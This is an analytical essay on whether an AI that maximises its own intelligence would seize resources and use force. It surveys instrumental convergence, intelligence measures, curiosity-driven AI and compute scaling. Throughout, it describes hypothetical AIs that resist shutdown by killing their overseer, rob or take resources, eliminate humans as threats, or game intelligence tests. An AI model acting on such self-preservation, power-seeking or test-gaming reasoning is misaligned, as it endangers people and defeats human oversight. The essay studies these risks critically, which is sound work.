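# Would an agent that maximises intelligence seize resources and use force?

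## The claim and the ideas it rests on

An intelligence-maximising agent is a hypothetical agent, usually an artificial one, whose only final goal (the only thing it values for its own sake) is to increase its own intelligence. The idea belongs to a debate among philosophers and computer scientists about what an advanced AI's goal implies about how it would treat everyone else. The usual examples in that debate are a robot that cares only about chess and a machine that cares only about paperclips. An agent that cares only about becoming more intelligent is less familiar, but it is also less far-fetched, because a whole industry is already trying to make AI systems more capable.

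The claim is that an agent that maximises intelligence would treat what others own as resources to take, treat anyone who could slow it down as a threat, and use force in both cases. Force here means deliberately seizing, disabling or destroying something, or harming someone, against the other party's will. Resources are matter, energy, computing hardware, money, data and anything else that lets an agent do more.

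### The argument in five steps

1. The agent's only final goal is the growth of its intelligence.
2. Growth in intelligence always needs more resources.
3. Some of the resources that others hold are worth taking.
4. Others can interfere with the agent, by switching it off, restricting it or changing its goal, so they are threats.
5. Force is the best response, both to the owners of useful resources and to anyone who could interfere.

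Any of these ideas can be false while the rest are true. A real system might value other things besides intelligence. An agent that valued only intelligence might still reach a point where better algorithms helped it more than extra hardware. Resources might be so plentiful that other people's are not worth taking. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) attributes roughly this view to Frank Tipler. And many people have no wish to interfere with an agent, or lack the means to do so.

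Whether an agent would use force depends on how force compares with the alternatives. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that the likelihood of an attack depends mainly on how much an AI expects to gain from conflict relative to cooperation. An AI that might beat humanity, but could not be confident of it, has a lower chance of success and also less motive to fight. Salib and Goldstein (2026) are more pessimistic. In their game-theoretic models of humans and AIs under present law, each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other side does. But they also think that letting AIs make contracts and hold property could reduce the danger, so the case for force depends on the legal setting as well as on each side's goals.

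### Final goals, instrumental goals and utility

An instrumental goal is a goal that an agent pursues only because it helps with a final goal. A salary is an everyday example. One person wants it for the rent, another for a sailing boat, and a third gives most of it away. Someone who knew nothing about their plans could still predict that all three would complain if the money stopped. It doesn't follow that they would do anything for money. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) writes that he hopes to be paid every month but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

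Most of the literature describes an agent's goals with a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. The agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability given some action, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

For an intelligence-maximising agent, $U(o)$ is just how intelligent the agent is in outcome $o$. The agent gives no weight to anything that doesn't change that number. Suppose buying a data centre gives the agent an expected score of 100, and stealing it gives 100.1 after accounting for the risk of getting caught. The agent steals it. If the two figures were swapped, the agent would buy it because buying scored higher, not out of consideration for the owner.

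The usual reason for assuming that an advanced AI would calculate like this comes from economics. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro set it out in a lecture in March 2008, which he later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive round in circles, wasting time and energy without ever ending up better off by their own standards. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent is open to such losses unless it acts as if it maximises expected utility. Omohundro inferred that a system able to rewrite itself would try to remove such weaknesses.

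That inference is less certain than the theorem. *AI prediction case study 5*, an analysis of Omohundro's argument, notes that an agent can be exploitable in theory but lose very little in practice. People fall for extended warranties, for example, without going bankrupt. An agent might also judge it dangerous to turn itself into a strict maximiser, because it would permanently lose any value it failed to write into its utility function. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes expected utility maximisation but doubts the argument that optimisation must produce it. These objections don't affect a thought experiment that stipulates a maximiser, but they do bear on how closely any real system would resemble one.

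### Could a very intelligent agent have such a narrow goal?

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, formulated the orthogonality thesis, the view that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The thesis is the standard reply to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent agent would abandon a goal such as maximising intelligence for a worthier one. Bostrom's examples include an agent that only wants to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means, which can serve a pointless end as well as a good one. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) explains the thesis as meaning that an advanced AI would use its intelligence to reach its goals and would not conclude that they were pointless.

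The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible. Bostrom says explicitly that it does not make every combination of intelligence and goal easy to build, and it gives no reason to expect that anybody will build an intelligence maximiser. Nick Land, a British philosopher, rejects the thesis because he thinks intelligence is the only goal that lasts. Mark Waser, quoted by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, objects instead that ethics is "an attractor in the space of intelligent behavior", because cooperation and trade are useful to almost everyone. That seems compatible with orthogonality, since an agent with a bizarre goal has reason to cooperate for as long as cooperation serves that goal.

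Bostrom allows for some exceptions. For example, a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long. An intelligence-maximising agent is the opposite case, because its goal pushes its intelligence upwards. Even if it could start at almost any level of intelligence, its goal and its intelligence do not vary independently over time.

### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

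Nobody can predict much from orthogonality alone. The predictions come from a second idea, that agents with very different final goals would share many instrumental ones. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in a conference volume in February 2008, is the classic statement. It lists several "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design:

- to model their own operation and improve themselves
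- to make their goals explicit as utility functions, and to approximate rational economic behaviour
- to protect those utility functions from modification, and their way of measuring utility from corruption
- to protect themselves from harm
- to acquire resources and use them efficiently.

Omohundro called these tendencies drives because they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an inner urge. His example is filing a tax return, which most people do but nobody would call a drive.

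Omohundro makes the claim most bluntly in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), which describes a robot that values only winning games of chess. The robot can't win if it is unplugged, so preventing that becomes a subgoal. If the robot believes that its roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it acquires the further subgoal of stopping the roboticist permanently, because nothing in its utility function counts against murder. It could also spend money on chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to rob banks. In general, Omohundro writes, such systems will be motivated to take what others have "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder".

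Trade comes first in that list, and he does not explain why an agent would move from trade to the last item. His later summary of the self-protection argument, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), makes the more modest claim that a player that wants to play good chess should try to avoid being turned off. This is hard to dispute, but it covers only avoiding shutdown and does not mention killing the roboticist.

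In the 2008 lecture Omohundro also said that the robot would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", a comparison people tend to remember. He explained that more space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, and that an agent has no built-in concern about whom it hurts in getting them. The comparison illustrates this indifference well, but it is a weaker guide to violence. In 2013 Omohundro gave figures of 4% for sociopaths' share of the population and 20% for their share of prisoners. Even in a country that locked up one person in a hundred, that would mean only about one sociopath in twenty was in prison. Staying out of prison doesn't prove good behaviour, but the figures fit his remark that laws and enforcement usually keep sociopaths from causing harm. He wanted AI systems to be restrained in the same way and to have cooperative goals, though enforcement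 might not restrain an agent much stronger than the enforcers.

*AI prediction case study 5* separates a weak reading of Omohundro from a strong one. The weak reading, which it finds nearly certain, is that an AI of generic design could end up with these drives. The strong reading is that it very likely would, which requires extra assumptions, including that the agent's goals are fairly simple and that it would sacrifice everything else to them. Humans don't fit the strong reading well, because many of them turn down power and make no effort to become more rational. An intelligence-maximising agent meets both assumptions by definition, so it is much closer to Omohundro's model than a human is, and probably closer than most AI systems anyone would want to build.

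Bostrom turned the list of drives into a thesis. In 2012 he defined an instrumental value as convergent if attaining it would make an agent more likely to reach its goal, for many different final goals and in many situations. He thinks several such values exist, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His own list consists of self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition.

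His claim is more qualified than popular versions of it. Agents that compete with others of similar power may lose more than they gain by acquiring resources, and he admits that strategy among powerful agents is poorly understood. Even the tendency of agents to keep their goals intact has exceptions. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that changes its goals so that it will always honour contracts, because others will then make deals with it.

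### What changes when improvement is the end

For the chess robot, self-improvement (better algorithms) and resources (more hardware) are both means of winning, and in principle it could have enough of either. Bostrom describes several ways in which an ordinary agent might stop making itself more intelligent. It might have reliable experts to consult, or find that further study isn't worth the effort. His extreme case is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there and digests part of its own brain. He expects an agent to place enormous value on cognitive enhancement only in special circumstances, such as when it has a fairly unbounded goal and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence.

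An intelligence-maximising agent needs no special circumstances to seek improvement. It values improvement for its own sake, so it would never be content to stop, and nobody has to argue that intelligence would help it achieve something else. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the usual chain of reasons: an AI seeks greater capability to achieve its goals, and greater capability calls for better hardware, which means using present resources well, acquiring more, and staying in existence, since destruction would be the ultimate hardware degradation. For the intelligence-maximising agent, capability is the goal itself, so only the later steps, about resources, rivals and force, need an instrumental justification, just as they would for a chess robot. The agent doesn't value hardware for its own sake, so if a neighbour's data centre would add nothing to its growth, it has no reason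 to want it.

Another difference is that instrumental convergence is used to reason about agents whose goals are unknown, whereas we know what an intelligence-maximising agent wants. Tarsney makes instrumental convergence precise by imagining an agent whose final goals are drawn at random, to represent our ignorance of what it wants. Something is a convergent instrumental goal if such an agent would be more likely than not to pursue it. We still have to examine what maximising intelligence requires, since knowing that most goals favour seizing resources, or that some don't, doesn't settle whether this one does.

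### Force and harm as a by-product

Many versions of the claim do not distinguish between two ways such an agent could do damage. One is force, as defined above. The other is harm as a by-product, which is damage the agent causes without aiming to, for example by using up resources that others need to live.

*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) gives a clear example of force, as an illustration it doesn't endorse. An AI with no dislike of humans might still wipe them out because that takes fewer resources than any other way of preventing their opposition, much as an execution costs less than a prison sentence. In *Godseed*, Özkural (2014) describes harm as a by-product. He considers an AI whose governing rule is "maximize intelligence", which is almost exactly the agent in question. He expects it to consume the energy and matter of the solar system and spread outwards "like a cancer", with no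 regard for life, but he doesn't describe it attacking anyone. The same paper describes another AI, whose only goal is to survive, that regards every other intelligent being as a potential threat and disposes of them, humans first. Özkural thinks it improbable that a misprogrammed AI would destroy humanity, so these are sketches of where a goal would lead, not forecasts.

Other authors mix the two. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite an imagined AI, directed to cure cancer, that might kidnap people as test subjects or cover the planet in robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere. They present both as undesirable side effects, although kidnapping is plainly a use of force. Their formal model also uses "seizing resources" in a technical sense that covers any action that enlarges the agent's pool of resources, such as building a solar panel. A theorem that agents seize resources in this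 sense does not show that they rob anybody. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) moves in a single sentence from an agent's reason to increase its resources to its taking them from other AIs or from humans.

A rough test for telling force from harm that is a by-product of taking resources is whether the agent would still have a reason to act if the victims were gone. Omohundro's chess robot acts to stop a roboticist, so it would have no reason to act if the roboticist were gone. An agent that digs up a town for the iron underneath would still dig if the town were empty, so the residents' deaths are a by-product. The two can occur together, since driving off residents who object to the digging is force. Bostrom's footnote covers both possibilities: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources."

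The distinction affects who is in danger and what anyone could do about it. Being weak and harmless gives some protection against an agent that attacks threats, but none against one that is using up the water. Those strong enough to make a credible threat of retaliation could make the agent more careful about damage it would otherwise have ignored, but the threat also gives the agent a reason to strike first.

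## What it means to have intelligence as a goal

An agent that maximises expected utility needs a number for every outcome, so an agent that values only intelligence needs a way of measuring it. No measure has won general acceptance. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected some thirty definitions from psychologists and AI researchers, many of which would make quite different goals. A definition from 1921 equates intelligence with knowledge and the capacity for it, and an agent that took this literally might build an enormous library. Another defines intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure. An agent that wanted only a high IQ score could get one from a set of special-purpose programs for number sequences and verbal analogies, and Legg and Hutter remark that such a machine might be almost useless at anything else.

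### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter's own definition is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, which means a rule that takes everything the agent has observed, done and received so far and returns its next action. What goes on inside the agent makes no difference to its score.
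- $\mu$ is an environment, such as a game, a puzzle or a whole simulated world. It answers each action with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Because the environment hands out the rewards, it also determines the goal.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment $\mu$.
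- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer.

One of their environments has two buttons, up and down, and gives a reward whenever the agent presses a different button from last time. The reward halves every round, so the total stays below 1. An agent that alternates gets every reward, an agent that presses at random gets half on average, and an agent that always presses the same button gets nothing. The agent's overall score is a weighted sum of its results across every environment in $E$.

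The weight is $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. This is a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. An agent also needs breadth to score well. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because chess is only one rather complicated environment and Deep Blue fails at trivial games. A crude program that keeps statistics on which actions have paid off easily gets a higher score.

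The measure has an upper bound. The expected reward in each environment is at most 1, and a basic result of information theory, the Kraft inequality, ensures that the weights add up to at most 1:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) \le \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \le 1$$

The highest score any agent can get is lower still, because some environments reward exactly what others punish, and an agent can't know at the start which one it is in. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, gets the highest score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but programs can approximate it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, still treats machine intelligence as a continuum that ends with AIXI.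 It notes that brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing amounts of computation to improve only linearly.

AIXI has the highest possible intelligence score, but it pursues reward. An intelligence-maximising agent would instead aim to maximise the score itself.

A real agent with this goal could always improve a little, but it would have less and less left to gain. The upper bound on the measure doesn't by itself make the agent cautious, because the measure ranks agents, and many different utility functions fit the same ranking. If the scores are rescaled so that AIXI gets 1, an agent at 0.9 might be offered a gamble with equal chances of ending up at 0.999 or at 0.8. The average is 0.8995, so an agent that values the raw score declines. An agent that instead values every tenfold reduction in its distance from AIXI equally ranks all agents in the same order, but its utility has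 no upper bound. It takes the gamble, because the chance of getting a hundred times closer outweighs the risk of falling twice as far behind.

Other measures have no ceiling. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) scores agents by ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity, and there is no largest ordinal.

Critics also dispute the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter concede that a different reference computer could change which of two agents scores higher, though they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines. This is a nuisance for researchers who want a definition, but for an agent that has the measure as its goal, the weights determine which abilities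 are worth improving.

Such an agent would also have to work with estimates, since nobody can compute $K$ exactly. Legg and Veness (2011) developed a practical approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Tests of this kind rely on a finite sample of environments, and Legg and Hutter had already warned that an agent might cheat by learning how the tester picks them. An agent that valued the estimate rather than the ability it measures would have a strong reason to do so.

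### From a measure to a goal

Even with a perfect measure of intelligence, somebody who wanted to build an intelligence maximiser would have to decide several things that the measure leaves open. The Legg-Hutter formula scores a fixed rule for acting, whereas a real agent changes over time, runs on hardware and can make copies of itself. As Genewein and colleagues point out, AIXI in its standard form can't represent itself as part of the world, so nothing in its environment can unplug it or give it more chips.

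One question is whose intelligence counts. An agent could value only its own intelligence, its successors' as well, or all the intelligence in the world. If it designs a better system and hands over its hardware, it loses all the intelligence it values in the first case but makes progress in the second. These two cases are hard to tell apart for software. Genewein and colleagues list the ability to copy an AI's memory along with its code among the main advantages of digital minds, and it is unclear whether a copy with a few improvements is the same agent or a new one.

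The agent's choices also depend on how it values intelligence over time. Suppose one plan takes the agent to level 100 for a year, after which it falls to zero, and another keeps it at level 20 for fifty years. An agent that cares about the highest level it ever reaches prefers the first plan, while an agent that adds up its level each year prefers the second, which totals 1,000 rather than 100.

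A total over time depends on how much the distant future counts. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 points a round with one that spends 80 rounds exploring, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 a round. After 100 rounds the quick agent has about 90 points and the explorer 36, but the explorer overtakes it after round 640. An intelligence maximiser faces the same choice whenever it can make an easy improvement now or put the effort into research that leads to a bigger one later.

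The usual solution is to discount, which means multiplying each year's value by a factor such as 0.95 for every year of delay. Level 100 then counts as about 60 if it is ten years away, and as 0.6 if it is a hundred years away. Genewein and colleagues say there is no uniquely correct discounting scheme for a task that never ends. Nor does discounting always help. On a measure without a ceiling, intelligence that grows by 10% a year outruns a factor of 0.95, because 1.10 × 0.95 is more than 1. The sum is then infinite, and the agent can't rank two plans that are both worth infinitely much. (Legg and Hutter avoid discounting by capping the total reward in each environment, but this settles how an agent does in a test, not how it should value its own growth.)

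The designer also has to choose whether the agent should value having capacity or using it. An idle data centre has capacity but doesn't use it. The Legg-Hutter measure is about capacity, since it includes how well an agent would do in environments it will never meet. But Legg and Hutter add that intelligence nobody applies would be "of no practical consequence". If the agent values use, the designer has to define what counts as use. Multiplying random numbers keeps processors busy, but few people would call it thinking. If solved problems count, the agent has a reason to look for problems or invent them. And if it doesn't discount the future, it may keep postponing the work, because it can always get more done later by building more capacity first.

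Similarly, an agent can be good at learning without knowing much. A child learns faster than an adult but can do less. Genewein and colleagues treat AIXI as a learning algorithm, so it is more fairly compared with an AI architecture and its training method than with a finished model. An agent that defined intelligence as the ability to learn would count a better way of learning as growth, but it might not count another year of study.

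Finally, the goal can have an end point. An agent might want to outperform every human at every task and place no value on anything beyond that. It could still spend effort making sure it had reached that point.

These are six of the goals that result:

| Goal | What the agent values | What adds nothing in itself |
|---|---|---|
| Own peak | The highest level it ever reaches | How long it stays there |
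| Own total over time | Its level in each period, added up, with or without a discount | Anyone else's intelligence |
| Line of successors | Its own level and that of the systems it builds or turns into | The survival of the present system |
| World total | The intelligence of all minds together | Which minds have it |
| Intelligence in use | Problems solved, or thinking done | Idle capacity |
| Fixed target | Having reached a set level | Anything above that level |

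Most of these goals can be combined. For example, an agent could value the world's total intelligence, discounted by 5% a year, and count only intelligence in use. People who talk about an AI that "maximises intelligence" rarely say which goal they mean, and arguments about one may not apply to another.

### Whether other minds have value to the agent

An agent that values only its own intelligence cares about other minds, as it does about hardware, only if they help it improve. If it also values its successors, it cares about a few more minds for their own sake, but only ones it made or turned into.

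An agent that values the total intelligence in the world loses something whenever it destroys a mind. This gives people real protection that they would not have from a chess robot or a paperclip machine. But the agent values the intelligence itself, so it would be willing to replace one mind with a better one. Suppose the people in a city contribute 100 units of intelligence, the energy and land that support them could run machines that contribute 300, and the changeover would lose 50. Replacing the people would then raise the total by 150. If the agent has spare energy and land elsewhere, it does better to build the machines there and keep the people too, so the danger to them depends on how scarce energy and land are.

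How the agent adds minds together also matters. It could give each mind a separate score and sum them. With the Legg-Hutter measure no mind can score more than 1, so once most minds are good, the main way to raise the total is to have more of them. If the energy that runs one mind at 0.9 could run a thousand simple ones at 0.1, the total goes up from 0.9 to 100. An agent with this goal might fill the world with crude learning programs, which is hardly what anyone means by maximising intelligence. (Philosophers who add up well-being across people have the same trouble with enormous populations of barely happy people.)

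Alternatively, it could score all minds together as a single agent. Copies would then add much less. Genewein and colleagues note that running more instances of the same system doesn't make an individual model more intelligent, although a well-organised collective may achieve far more than any of its members. People would be valuable for whatever they contribute that the machines can't supply themselves, and that contribution might fall to nothing. Genewein and colleagues consider defining superintelligence as the point at which a system performs virtually the same with or without help from a large group of humans. They decide against this definition, partly because such a system would still need humans to direct it towards results that humans find worthwhile. An agent that cared only about the collective score would have no use for that direction, so once the machines reached that point,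 it would lose nothing by doing without people.

### Agents that seek knowledge

In 2011 Laurent Orseau, a computer scientist now at Google DeepMind, mathematically defined close relatives of the intelligence maximiser, agents whose only goal is to learn about their environment. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of such agents, says they are worth studying partly because they need no outside reward, and knowledge is an objective quantity once the designer has fixed the hypotheses and their initial probabilities.

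Ordinary agents explore because it helps them achieve some other goal. AIXI, for example, stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about its environment. A knowledge-seeking agent has no other goal, so it never has to weigh exploring against using what it knows, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains.

There are several versions, and the differences between them are important. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) gives the formulas. In one version, which Orseau named after Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, the agent's utility is

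$$u(x) = -\log \xi(x)$$

where $\xi(x)$ is the probability the agent had assigned to what it then observed. The less it expected an observation, the more it values it. With logarithms to base 2, a fair coin toss is worth one bit, and a thousand tosses are worth a thousand bits. So this agent could happily spend eternity tossing a coin. Leike and Hutter discuss the weakness in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), where they call agents of this type entropy-seeking and contrast them with information-seeking ones.

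An information-seeking agent values an observation by how much it changes the agent's probabilities for its hypotheses. If four hypotheses are equally likely and an observation rules out two of them, the agent gains one bit. It gains nothing from tossing a coin that it already knows to be fair, because the result is no evidence for or against any hypothesis. This agent ignores noise, but it can run out of things to learn. With four equally likely hypotheses, it can gain at most two bits in total.

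Knowledge and intelligence are different goals. Legg and Hutter insist that knowledge counts towards intelligence only if the agent can use it. *maximal curiousity is not useful*, an essay by a critic of curiosity as a goal for AI, distinguishes people who want truths in order to make predictions from, for example, a child who learns about dinosaurs out of love for them. An intelligence maximiser wants truths that make it more capable, whereas Orseau's agents are more like the child. These agents value people as something to learn about, at least until there is nothing left to learn.

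### Would a curious AI spare humanity?

Elon Musk has proposed something similar as a safety plan. In July 2023 he presented his new company, xAI, in a discussion on Twitter. McBride and Metz (2023) reported in *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'* that the company would seek to understand the universe and compete with OpenAI. Musk said the AI should be "maximally curious" and "maximally truth-seeking". He expected it to be on humanity's side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", much as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming a morality into the AI, which raises the question of whose morality to use.

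Three days later the blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He likes the idea of an AI that wants to understand the universe, but not as the whole safety plan. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, he writes, and this usually goes badly for the flies. An AI that finds humans interesting might find their suffering more interesting than their happiness, or make half of them suffer as a control group. It might also get bored. Scientists have built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, and once they found out, they went back to less pleasant experiments.

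Alexander also doubts that leaving human society intact is an efficient way to study it. A curious AI could dissect a few thousand people, work out the basic principles and simulate the rest. He asks why it would prefer humans to intelligent lizard-people, and which part of us it would be curious about. If fingerprints turned out to be less predictable than cooking, it might grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone sludge. He predicts that it would scan all humans, destroy the originals, run simulations, and eventually take the Earth apart to build a very large particle accelerator.

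Some of Alexander's other examples concern an AI that learned a slightly wrong version of curiosity, and Orseau's formulas help to sort them. Alexander worries that such an AI might replace people with random noise, because noise is more complex. The entropy-seeking agent has this flaw, but the information-seeking agent doesn't. He also imagines an AI that empties the solar system to be certain it knows every fact about it. That would suit an agent that values certainty, but not one that values learning, since there is little to learn from an empty solar system. Careful definitions therefore deal with some of his cases, but not the fruit flies, because an agent that values learning in exactly the right sense still has no reason to care what happens to its subjects.

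Musk gave his fullest recent defence of the idea in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison in February 2026. Patel asked whether humans were the most interesting collection of atoms. Musk first said they were more interesting than rocks. When Patel asked why the AI wouldn't find robots more interesting, Musk answered that scope matters as well as scale. He argued that getting rid of humanity would free resources for only a very small number of extra robots, all much alike, and the AI would never find out how humanity might have developed.

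This is a better argument than the one about Mars. Its premise is that keeping humanity takes few resources, while losing it would be irreversible. An agent that can't yet tell which facts about people will matter also has a reason to keep the people themselves and not only a scan of them. But Patel objected that the AI could make a million different kinds of robot. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes the same point in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* and adds that a maximiser compares humanity with everything else it could do with the same resources, not just with rocks or identical robots. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their book about superintelligence, that happy, healthy, free people are not an efficient means of producing truths. At most, Musk's argument gives a curious AI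 a reason to preserve some humans, without establishing how many or under what conditions.

Musk himself told Patel that these were probabilities, not certainties, that trying was better than not trying, and that humans would not stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than themselves. The goal he described also goes well beyond curiosity, since he said that understanding the universe requires spreading intelligence and consciousness, in as many types as possible. That is close to the world total in the table, with a bonus for variety. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Musk expects human intelligence to fall below 1% of the total at some point. An agent that valued only the total would then accept the loss of humanity in return for any gain above 1%, so humanity's survival would depend on the bonus for variety.

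SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, and its prospectus, Space Exploration Technologies' *S-1/A*, uses different wording again. It describes Grok, xAI's model, as a truth-seeking AI built on Musk's mission to enable humanity to understand the universe. Mowshowitz thinks the difference is crucial. The goal requires humans if they are the ones who must understand, but if any mind will do, the question of where humanity is going is easiest to answer when humanity is going nowhere. In August 2026 Musk was still arguing that his company needed to build powerful AI before others did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, could make no sense of his reason.

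Whether anyone could build a maximally curious AI is a separate problem. Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. Alexander imagines an AI that uncovers lost Mayan cities, sends probes to the moons of Neptune and passes every test of curiosity, but has a different goal. He would prefer an AI that follows orders, partly because it would stop dissecting people when told to. Yudkowsky and Soares point to Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after xAI had instructed it not to shy away from well-substantiated politically incorrect claims. Anyone trying to build an intelligence maximiser would face the same difficulty, because rewarding a system for becoming more capable doesn't ensure that it pursues capability for its own sake.

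## How much energy and computing the goal calls for

An AI system can become more capable by running better algorithms or by using more hardware. Only the second directly requires more chips and electricity. Whether maximising intelligence requires ever more resources therefore depends on how far better algorithms can replace hardware, and on whether extra hardware ever stops helping.

### Better algorithms and more hardware

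Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 AI models on a single scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 tests. They then related capability to training compute, the number of calculations that go into training a model:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here $C$ is capability, $F$ is training compute, $k$ is the return to compute and $b$ is the quality of the algorithms. Data from three families of Meta's LLaMA models give an estimate of 0.168 for $k$, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units to $C$. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about one unit apart on this scale. With unchanged algorithms, closing that gap would take roughly 500 times the compute.

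Better algorithms can substitute for more computing. The compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of about six each year. This estimate is very uncertain, because results from the three families range from no improvement to a factor of fifty. At the central figure, an agent with fixed hardware would still gain about 0.3 units a year as long as it kept finding new ideas.

Some of the gains come from later stages of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, the first stage, but had capability scores of 127 and 149. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use an estimate that ten times the training compute adds about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled version of the scale above.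 If both scores are on that index, the gap between the two models would otherwise have taken about 30 times the compute. Lorica attributes much of the gap to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success, though this also uses compute. Epoch AI, which publishes the index, gives GPT-5 a score of 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro about 158.6 in March 2026, a difference equivalent to nearly four times the compute.

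Better algorithms reduce an agent's need for hardware only if it is aiming for a set level of intelligence. With a sixfold improvement in algorithms, such an agent can reach that level with a sixth of the hardware. An agent that wants the highest possible level keeps all its hardware and uses the better algorithms too. In the formula, better algorithms raise $b$ but leave $k$ unchanged, so ten times the hardware adds 0.39 units however good the algorithms are.

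The formula may understate the value of hardware. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small language models without recent improvements to see how much compute each one saved. Most saved little, and together they cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. The exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers, the type behind today's language models. It cut the compute needed by a factor of about 8 at a modest level of performance and 29 at a higher one. Extrapolating to the compute developers used in 2023 gives a factor of 352. This switch and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of the gains they reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

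An agent confined to a small computer would miss most of such gains. It might also fail to find the best algorithms, because they can look unimpressive in small trials. But the factor of 352 is a long extrapolation from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest another explanation: researchers may have found algorithms that suit large machines because their machines kept getting larger. An agent that couldn't expand would have more reason to look for algorithms that suit small ones.

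Research also needs computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how four AI companies changed their mix of staff and compute as wages and computing prices changed between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if researchers can largely stand in for compute and close to 0 if neither is much use without more of the other. Their estimate was 2.58 when they counted total research compute, and about 0 when they counted experiments close in size to the largest models. With 27 data points and rough estimates of research compute, they couldn't tell which was right. If the higher estimate is right, an agent could find better algorithms by reasoning more on the hardware it has, but if the lower one is right, it would need more hardware for each round of progress.

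In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds that AI progress keeps accelerating with a fixed stock of chips and human researchers in 49% of his simulations. The most likely bottleneck was efficiency, meaning how much research an AI gets done per unit of compute. His central estimate is that each doubling of cumulative research effort yields 1.07 doublings of efficiency, barely above the 1 that acceleration requires, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. The model leaves out any shortage of compute for training or experiments, so the true odds may be lower. Cunningham and colleagues judge that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself. They calculate that this would require each extra point on the index to make research 15% more productive, and the recent figure is at most about 9%.

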